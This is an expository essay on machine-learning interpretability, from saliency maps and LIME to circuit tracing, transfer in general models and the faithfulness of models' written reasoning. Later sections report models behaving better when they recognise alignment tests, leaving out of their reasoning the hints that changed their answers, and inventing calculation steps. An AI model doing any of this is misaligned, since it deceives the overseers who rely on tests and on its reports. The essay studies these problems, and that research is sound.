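By 2018 researchers had many ways of drawing such maps and often judged them by how sensible they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two better tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that shows why the trained network recognised a bird should change.

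In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If, for example, the explanation of a diagnosis stayed the same when the network was trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

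The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses slopes at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained network.

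Some methods multiply each slope by the value of its pixel, which copies some of the photograph into the map. Their maps therefore still showed the outline of the bird when the network's weights were random. But the signs were random too, so the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for or against the answer. Someone comparing the pictures by eye could easily have mistaken the random network's map for a real explanation.

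*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results depend on the task. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The paper describes tasks with two objects in each picture, such as a shape and a digit, where only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these tasks, since its maps highlighted the object that mattered and differed visibly from those of a random network.

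A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing is also only weak evidence for a method, because a map can depend on a network's weights and still misrepresent how the network uses the picture. The tests have nevertheless become standard. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) includes both in its review of the field, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test even to a model designed to let people see how it uses each patch of an image.

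### Hiding parts of the input

Gradients require access to a network's internal calculations. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any classifier. To explain why a model labelled a photograph "wolf", it proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
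2. It greys out random selections of patches and records the model's output for each altered photograph.
3. It fits a weighted sum of a few patches to these outputs, giving more importance to altered photographs that are closer to the original.
4. It displays the patches with the largest positive weights.

Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z)(f(z) − g(z′))²

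Here f is the model being explained and z is an altered photograph. The list z′ has a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each hidden patch, and πₓ(z) is larger when z is closer to the original photograph x. L therefore measures how badly g approximates f near x, while Ω(g) penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any g that uses more than ten patches.

Suppose a photograph has two patches, the animal and the snow, and a model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when the snow is visible and 0.2 when it isn't, whether or not the animal is visible. The weighted sum 0.2 + 0.7 × snow + 0 × animal describes this model perfectly. Now suppose another model outputs 1 if both patches are visible and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations count equally, the best weighted sum gives each patch a weight of 0.5. This wrongly suggests that showing either patch alone would raise the output by 0.5, when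 in fact the output would stay at 0.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a weighted sum may be unfaithful when a model combines its inputs in such ways. They added that image patches can't explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone. To measure faithfulness, they used simple text classifiers that relied on at most ten words per review, so they knew the right explanation. LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is direct evidence of faithfulness, but only for models simple enough to understand without LIME.

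In one experiment, most people without training in machine learning could use LIME's explanations to pick the better of two text classifiers, even though the worse one had scored higher on held-out messages. Both sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The worse one, a support vector machine, was right on 94% of the held-out messages but only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about religion. LIME's explanations of its answers contained words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. This word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The better one, a version trained without many such words, was right on 88.6% of the held-out messages and 69.0% of the web pages.

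In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

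No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from having a second look. The classifier also relied on a single crude shortcut, which the explanations showed correctly. The experiment shows that people can use a correct explanation, but it did not test whether they would notice a wrong one.

### A tag in the corner of the photograph

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a shortcut that nobody had planted. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers examined two classifiers trained on photographs from the PASCAL challenge, which Braun had cited. One used features designed by people, and the other was a neural network. Both did very well on the test photographs, including those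 of horses.

To see what the classifiers were using, the researchers drew heat maps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the output score and passes it back through the model, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

In this formula, Rⱼ is the share of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j. The shares of all the pixels add up to the original score. These shares differ from gradients. If the score is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, the gradient is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ appears more important, although the whole score of 10 came from x₂.

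For some photographs of horses, the network's heat map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag in that corner naming their source, and almost no other photographs did. Like other shortcuts, the tag helped identify horses in the test photographs too. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

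These edits are better evidence than the heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that, for a common type of network, one version of relevance propagation is equivalent to multiplying each slope by its pixel's value. Maps made that way still showed the bird after the network had lost everything it had learned. But the researchers who cut out the tag first had to suspect it, and they did so because of the heat maps. Unlike Pomerleau, they found the shortcut before the model had visibly failed.

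Looking through thousands of heat maps is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that sorts them into groups with similar patterns. With it, they found that the neural network had a shortcut too. The network accepted only square images, so photographs of other shapes needed padding at the edges. The padding on aeroplane photographs was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heat maps themselves. They then confirmed that a different kind of padding changed the network's output considerably.

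Heat maps can also show that a program has learned something sensible. As a network learned to play Breakout, the highlighted areas moved from the ball and paddle to the corners of the wall, where the network had begun digging tunnels through the bricks as good human players do. In a pinball game, by contrast, heat maps showed that another network ignored the flippers. It scored by repeatedly nudging the table, which would have ended the game on a real machine.

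### Explaining one model with another

In a 2017 talk in Sydney, Norvig questioned whether people's own explanations are any better. He said that people asked by psychologists why they made a decision produce an explanation afterwards, which "may not be the true explanation". He suggested that researchers might therefore end up training one system to give answers and another to explain them (Computerworld, quoted in Peng, 2017, *The Machines Learn But We Don't*).

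Peng, a statistician, accepted the point about people but replied that a second model good enough to explain the first could perhaps replace it, if it were only slightly less accurate. He added that societies know how to hold people accountable but haven't agreed on how to do so for machines. He also took Norvig to be admitting that such models teach people nothing about the data. That claim is too strong, because Baehrens and colleagues learned something about steroids from a model that wasn't designed to be readable.

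Norvig's comparison shows that people often rely on explanations that may be false, but not that doing so is safe. Machines also allow tests that are impossible with people. An experimenter can give a network the same photograph a thousand times, changing one patch each time, and can restore the network to exactly its earlier state.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, developed Peng's question into a general argument against post hoc explanation. If a simple model agreed with a black box in every case, people could use the simple model instead. Otherwise, the simple model must misdescribe the black box in some cases, and a user may not know which. For example, an explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases.

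Even perfect agreement would not show why a model gave its answer, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons, as the handshake table and the formula do. Rudin's example is a program that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release. Most such programs use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in American data. A second model could therefore imitate one of them quite well by using race, and its explanation would then be that someone was rated high risk for being black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. This is hard to check because the company keeps the program secret.

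Rudin adds that heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same for a single photograph of a dog. Publishing only the map for the correct answer hides this problem.

Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can read from the start. Three rules about age and the number of past crimes predict new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of 130 entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires giving up interpretability. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more by reading its models,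 finding errors in the data and correcting them.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* supports this, since its readable pneumonia model was at least as accurate as the models it was compared with. Rudin proposed that anyone who wants to use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives should first have to prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* predicts that such a rule would keep black boxes out of nearly all these decisions.

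However, Rudin's evidence comes mainly from data whose features already mean something, such as age or a blood test. Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued that readable models can be less accurate or less flexible, and that a sum of five to ten features may suit a medical score but not text. Bau describes how readable methods fell behind as datasets grew in the late 1990s, when decision trees did worse than n-gram models at predicting language. Rudin acknowledges the large gains from deep learning in computer vision and hopes to build some interpretability into such networks. The proposed rule therefore makes sense for courts and hospitals that work with tables of data. It helps less with large language models, because nobody has a readable model that can do what they do.

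A partial explanation of a model can be true, so the argument that explanations must be wrong also has a gap. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) separate being explainable from being understandable in *What is Interpretability?* They argue that a complete list of a network's calculations would explain its output, however long the list was, but nobody could understand it. Interpretation means turning such an explanation into a more understandable one, which may cover only part of the original. The statement "This classifier relies on the tag", for example, leaves out almost everything about the classifier, but the experiment with the Ferrari confirms it. Rudin shows that a simple stand-in can't match every output of a complicated network, but this doesn't rule out true statements about parts of the network.

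### Tracing the steps inside a language model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the internal computations that produce a trained network's outputs. In language models, this is hard to do by studying individual units, because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. A likely reason is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

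Researchers at Anthropic addressed this by training a second network to imitate parts of the first. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the layers that process each token separately with a much larger set of new units, called features, and allowed only a few to be active at once. Training minimises

Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

where y is the output of an original layer, ŷ is the imitation's version of it, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Because of the penalty, many of the features respond to a single thing that people can name, such as Texas. The researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model released in 2024, they trained 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for a typical token.

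For a particular prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the answer. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active s is, and w is the weight of the connection between them. A full graph can have millions of links, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by only 20%.

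Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such a graph to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it by changing activity inside Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles pasting the tag onto the Ferrari, except that the researchers changed an intermediate step instead of the input. A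 behavioural test could not easily have distinguished memory from reasoning here, because both give "Austin".

The same method showed planning in poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before Haiku began the second, and changing them at that point affected the second line's last word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

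### How much the graphs leave out

The researchers selected these examples from their successes. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their best imitation of a small 18-layer model on its own, it predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones, where it was very confident.

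To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms, which nobody can interpret, to make the imitation's output match the model's exactly. In one example, someone disguised a request for malicious software by scrambling its capitalization and spelling, and Haiku refused. The graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

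Even an imitation that matches the model's output exactly may work differently inside. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing one feature at a time and measuring the effect on others. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, which is good but far from perfect. Some of this agreement is built into the method, because the researchers hold part of the network fixed when they intervene. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answers, such as the switch to Sacramento.

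The original graphs did not show why a model attends to certain earlier words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph showed that "Sally" had occurred earlier, but not that the model picked it because it followed "Aunt". In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) extended the method to include such steps. By then outsiders could also make graphs of other models with software from Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

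### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

Researchers disagree about whether these gaps will close. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, set out what the field had not solved. At the end of the year, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would work on specific safety problems instead. Neel Nanda, who explained the decision in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), had already told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

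The team based its decision partly on a failed prediction. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which extract features in a similar way to Anthropic's method. The researchers expected classifiers built from a few such features to handle unfamiliar data better because people could understand them. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this turned out to be largely false. The result is some evidence against the hope that readable models will also transfer better to new data, but it concerns one technique and may reflect badly chosen features.

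The same post describes a success that did not require full understanding of the model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of its existing alignment tests, but the model was also much better at recognising tests. When researchers identified a pattern in its internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This showed that the 0% was misleading, although the researchers had not explained how Sonnet 4.5 chose its actions. The subtraction only partly removed the problem, so 8% may not be the true rate either.

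*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disagrees with the change of direction, arguing that researchers are finding simpler circuits and testing more rigorously whether they are faithful. A later essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that if practical tests require a method to beat alternatives that never look inside the model, researchers will keep whatever scores best, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Chomsky had made the same complaint about programs that predict language. A defender of the pragmatic approach could answer, as Norvig did, that success is some evidence of understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a method for explaining image networks to design a better network.

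## Now that models carry skills across many domains, are they explained?

Braun argued in 2011 that people who understand their data are prepared for new tasks, and implied that programs without that understanding would handle new tasks badly. General-purpose models now design proteins and steer robots, although nobody can trace more than a small part of what happens inside the models. They may understand more than anyone has shown, or transfer may not need the kind of understanding Braun had in mind. The tasks may also be less new to the models than they look.

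### Layers that work for more than one task

Transfer improved partly because a network trained for one task contains layers that are useful for others. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested which layers these are. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into halves A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, kept their weights fixed, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network did as well as network B, the copied layers were as useful for B's categories as for A's.

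A drop in accuracy could have another cause, however. Neighbouring layers learn together and come to depend on each other's details, so cutting a network in the middle may do damage even if the copied layers suit the new task. To measure this damage, the researchers also kept the first few layers of network B, reset the rest and trained them on B again. Finally, they made versions of both networks in which the copied layers could change. Network B itself was right 62.5% of the time, and the other networks compared with it as follows:

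| Copied layers | During training on B | Accuracy compared with network B |
|---|---|---|
| From B | Frozen | Equal for one or two layers, lower for three to six (especially four and five), nearly equal for seven |
| From A | Frozen | Almost equal for one or two layers, slightly lower for three, clearly lower for four to seven |
| From B | Free to change | About equal |
| From A | Free to change | 1.6 percentage points higher on average |

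The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Copying three to five layers reduced performance, mostly by breaking the links between layers. Copying six or seven reduced it mostly because the features were specialised for the original task. Frozen layers also transferred less well when one half of the data contained only man-made things and the other only natural ones.

Nobody had expected the gain from copying layers trained on A and letting them change during training on B. The gain lasted through 450,000 steps of training on B. Longer training doesn't explain it, because the networks that started from layers trained on B were trained for just as long and hardly improved.

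Some layers of this network worked for both halves of ImageNet and others worked mainly for one, whereas Braun wrote as if a program either understood its data or didn't. But the halves were not very different from each other. ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, from tabbies to cheetahs, and a random split puts six or seven of them in each half.

### Training on almost everything

The next step was to make the first task so broad that few later tasks would be entirely unrelated to it. A language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, including recipes, court rulings, chess games, chemistry papers and computer programs. It has to use the same parameters for all of these. Engineers can then train the model a little further on a particular task, as Sakaguchi and colleagues did with RoBERTa, or users can describe the task in words. GPT-3's score on the Winograd sentences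 was an early sign of how well describing the task works.

Protein design is a more distant use. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and drug designers often want a small protein that binds to a given target. Specialised models such as RFdiffusion learn to design these from data on known proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, presents designs that general-purpose models produced by reasoning and writing code. For a target on immune cells called IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the new protein and its target might interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore suitable shapes.

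Specialised models still generated the amino acid sequences for these shapes and selected candidates for testing. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the results. Of the 322 designs that a partner company tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each of five targets. A 2023 paper on RFdiffusion reported 19%, but such rates depend on how strictly researchers screen candidates before testing and what they count as binding. In a second experiment, the model redesigned the loops that six antibody fragments use to bind their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound to it.

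Controlling a body is even further from predicting text. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task ten times in new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

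The skills were very uneven. Astra always played the right melody on a toy piano, added correctly on an abacus and fitted a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

Models have made similar progress in controlling real robots. The robotics company XDOF lets models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

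### Is this transfer or wider coverage?

People seem to have discovered Astra's skill with robots almost by accident. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI had advertised the model's ability to use computers. Its demonstrations included 3D models of a house and a car transmission, which made people wonder whether it could also control a robot. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes, and after five rounds it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

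A skill that nobody advertised may come from training data even when it looks like transfer. The employee worked on robotics, so OpenAI may well have had robot data, and outsiders can't check whether Astra trained on any. If it did, part of its success comes from wider coverage, meaning its training already included examples of the domain.

The two explanations predict different results if somebody leaves the domain out of the training data. Suppose that a company trained three models: one on a small amount of unrelated data, one on broad data without any robots, and one on broad data with robots. If s is a model's score on robot tasks, then

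gain from transfer = s(broad without robots) − s(unrelated)

gain from coverage = s(broad with robots) − s(broad without robots)

Suppose the first model scores 5 and the last scores 61, a difference of 56 points. Transfer accounts for 45 of those points if the middle model scores 50, but only 5 if it scores 10.

Small experiments have come close to this. Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network that had never seen B's categories. Sun and colleagues left strong cyclones out of a weather model's training data. Doing the same with a model like Astra would mean training it again, which would be extremely expensive. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as robot data. A physics textbook probably doesn't, but code that simulates a mechanical arm might.

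Evidence that is easier to gather is less conclusive. In the protein work, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2's sequences with existing proteins that bind the same targets. For three targets, the typical new sequence differed from the existing one by 50%, 43% and 15%, so the model didn't simply copy those proteins, though it could have drawn on other published sequences. According to a Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), OpenAI thought memory might have affected some of the computer benchmarks.

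The humanoid test used new scenes to guard against memorised movements, but each model had already practised the task. The failures may be more informative. The web has plenty of advice on loading dishwashers, but it didn't help the models put a plate in a rack. Whatever the models learned from text carried over better to finding the right piano keys than to handling dishes and clothes. The pattern isn't perfect, since fitting a part onto a cart also takes careful handling.

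Training in one kind of reasoning doesn't always help with another. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares these models with ordinary ones from the same series on questions about what other people believe or intend. The reasoning models did better on the ToMBench test, but did worse in every comparison on ToMATO and in most comparisons on a third test.

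Coverage is enough for many purposes. A factory owner who wants parts fitted onto carts has no reason to care whether the robot's skill came from similar examples or from general principles, as long as the work stays the same. The difference matters when the work changes, which is also when Braun expected understanding to help. But successful transfer doesn't prove understanding, so showing that a model understands would also require evidence about how it gets its answers.

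### Asking a model how it adds

One source of such evidence is the model's own account. In its work on proteins, OpenAI wrote that the models' reasoning and code "suggest they draw on math, physics, chemistry, and biological knowledge", as quoted by the Japanese site らぼまる in *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026). The code is good evidence for this because it ran, but the written reasoning is less certain evidence.

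Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a clear mismatch in a very simple task. When Claude was asked to add 36 and 59, attribution graphs showed two parallel paths leading to its answer, 95. One path estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method is correct, but the researchers had found a different one inside the model. They suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. Norvig's remark that people produce explanations after the fact fits this case.

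Other models also seem to add without carrying. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three medium-sized language models and found that they represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A number's position along the helix gives its size, and numbers at the same position around the coil share a remainder, such as the last digit. To add two numbers, the models appear to combine the numbers' angles around the helix, much as one turns the hand of a clock.

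If a full turn stands for ten, each unit is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and 180° stands for 5. This gives the last digit of 15 without a step for carrying, because a full turn leads back to the starting angle.

As with the handshake table and formula, a correct answer doesn't show which procedure produced it, and in this case neither did a fluent and mathematically sound explanation. The explanation would help a child learn addition, but it would mislead an engineer trying to predict what kinds of mistakes the model might make, because forgetting to carry is a mistake in a method the model wasn't using.

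The steps a model writes down can also match the ones it used. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the Anthropic researchers found internal features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily calculate, it wrote that it had done a calculation, and they found no trace of one. If they suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to it.

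### Does written reasoning mention the hint?

Looking inside a model is laborious, so researchers have also tested written reasoning from the outside. Chen and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models the same questions twice, once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in only 39% of these cases.

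A follow-up, *Lie to Me* (2026), reports that the same model acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 74.8% of the time. It suggests three reasons why this figure is higher: the new hints were more explicit, the company may have updated the model, and the program that judged the answers used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how honest or open a model is in general. In both studies, the model often failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer, and it did so about a quarter of the time even in the follow-up.

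Many reasoning models produce two texts, a long working-out and then a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares them in 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hint

- only in the working-out in 55.4% of cases
- only in the answer in 0.5%
- in neither in 11.8%.

Both texts mentioned the hint in the remaining 32.3% of cases. Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with nearly nine tenths for someone who read the working-out.

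When a model left a hint out of its answer, it had usually still registered the hint. It is less clear whether the model's written reasoning reflects what caused the answer. A model that mentions every hint it reads would score well on this test even if it couldn't distinguish the hints that influenced it from those that didn't. To rule this out, researchers would also have to count how often a model mentions hints that made no difference.

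Hints are also an easy case, because they are part of the text the model has read. The two paths Claude used for addition are not in the text, so Claude would need some access to its own internal activity to describe them.

### What models can report about themselves

Models do have some access of this kind. In the same work on Claude, Anthropic asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and Claude answered basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, who is not a known athlete, Claude answered that it didn't know. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude claimed that Batkin played chess.

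In this case, Claude's "I don't know" depended on an internal state that normally tracks whether the name is familiar, and changing that state changed what Claude wrote. The answer was therefore more than a phrase copied from people. But Claude sometimes recognises a name without knowing much else about the person, and then it may invent an answer.

Researchers have also tested whether models can recognise their own bad reasoning. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), they collected answers in which a model had taken a plainly illogical step without admitting it. They then gave each model its own answers in a separate conversation and asked it to look for illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its answers with a confirmed error, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged two out of two. Weaker models flagged only some of theirs, and one version of Qwen flagged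 three out of ten. The researchers concluded that the strongest models are aware of making these errors.

This goes further than the results support. Sonnet flagged all 13 errors, but it also wrongly flagged 40 of the other 56 answers, or 71%. A judge that flagged 71% of answers at random would catch all 13 errors only about once in 80 tries, so Sonnet could probably tell good answers from bad ones to some degree. The test also shows only that Sonnet can find a mistake in a finished text, and it might find the same mistake in somebody else's answer. The test doesn't show that Sonnet noticed the mistake while writing.

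Models' reports about themselves are useful in some areas and wrong in others, and researchers usually have to look inside the model or change its input to find out which. The reports are a good source of hypotheses, but an engineer who relied on them alone would have wrongly believed that Claude adds numbers by carrying the one.

### Predicting what a model will do with new data

An explanation that captures how a model works should help people predict what the model will do in untried situations. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to train by the hundred. Each network read a row of up to 40 brackets and answered "true" or "false". In the training data, every "true" row was properly nested, like `(())`, and every "false" row had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like `(()`.

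Two rules fit these data perfectly. One returns "true" if a row has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The rules disagree about a row like `())(`, which has two of each but fails the second rule at the third bracket. The training data contained no such rows.

The researchers trained 270 networks with different sizes, settings and random starting points, and all of them were at least 99% accurate on held-out rows of the familiar kind. On 1,000 rows like )(, some networks counted the brackets, others checked the nesting, and a few used only the first bracket. That last rule would have failed on many familiar rows, so the networks that used it must have used a better one there. An ordinary test on held-out data could not have distinguished these groups.

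Li and colleagues tried to tell the networks apart by examining how they processed familiar rows of brackets. Transformers contain components called attention heads, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier position. In some networks, a head distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from the rest. A natural guess was that these networks were checking the nesting, and most of them did so on the new rows.

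The researchers then disabled the pattern by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with one type of head got worse at applying the nesting rule, as one would expect if the head was helping. Networks with another type got better, so those heads had been interfering with the nesting check, even though their presence predicted that a network would perform it.

An explanation can therefore predict behaviour without being faithful. Li and colleagues accept this and argue that predicting what a model will do is a worthwhile goal in itself. Their position is close to Norvig's view of language, except that the phenomenon to explain is now a trained network, and a follower of Chomsky could raise the same objection. Someone who knew only the correlation and strengthened those heads to reinforce the nesting rule would have weakened the rule.

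The experiment also suggests that testing faithfulness by changing something inside a model can miss a mechanism that matters a great deal in a new domain if the test uses only familiar data. Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar rows by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on new rows. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used almost the same puzzle that Chomsky had presented in 2011. They trained 79 networks to turn sentences like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into questions. Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front gives the right question. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn that does wait can move", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Does my unicorn that wait can move?" Some networks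 learned one rule and some the other. Again, an attention pattern on familiar sentences predicted which rule a network had learned, but this time disabling the pattern made almost no difference.

Predictions about new data can also settle disputes between explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model whose treatment of gender has two plausible explanations. The model may rely on people's professions, or it may use gender directly. Researchers can reproduce the evidence for both. To learn which explanation to act on when trying to correct the model, they need to test it on unfamiliar sentences for which the two predict different translations.

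Researchers have had some success with larger models. Li and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who studied a language model's attention patterns during a counting task. They used these patterns to work out a specific way the model could fail, and confirmed it by constructing a kind of visual illusion. Li and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that features that cause a model's answers on familiar data predict its errors on unfamiliar data better than features that don't. This supports faithful explanations more than the bracket experiment does. But Google DeepMind found that classifiers built from readable features mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better.

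These successes concern single, well-defined tasks. Li and colleagues knew in advance which rules their networks might learn, and they could compare hundreds of networks trained on the same data. Nobody has a list of the rules GPT-6.2 Astra might be following in a kitchen, or hundreds of copies of it that behave differently to compare. Artificial Analysis had to let language models try 90 times to find out that they could not load a dishwasher.
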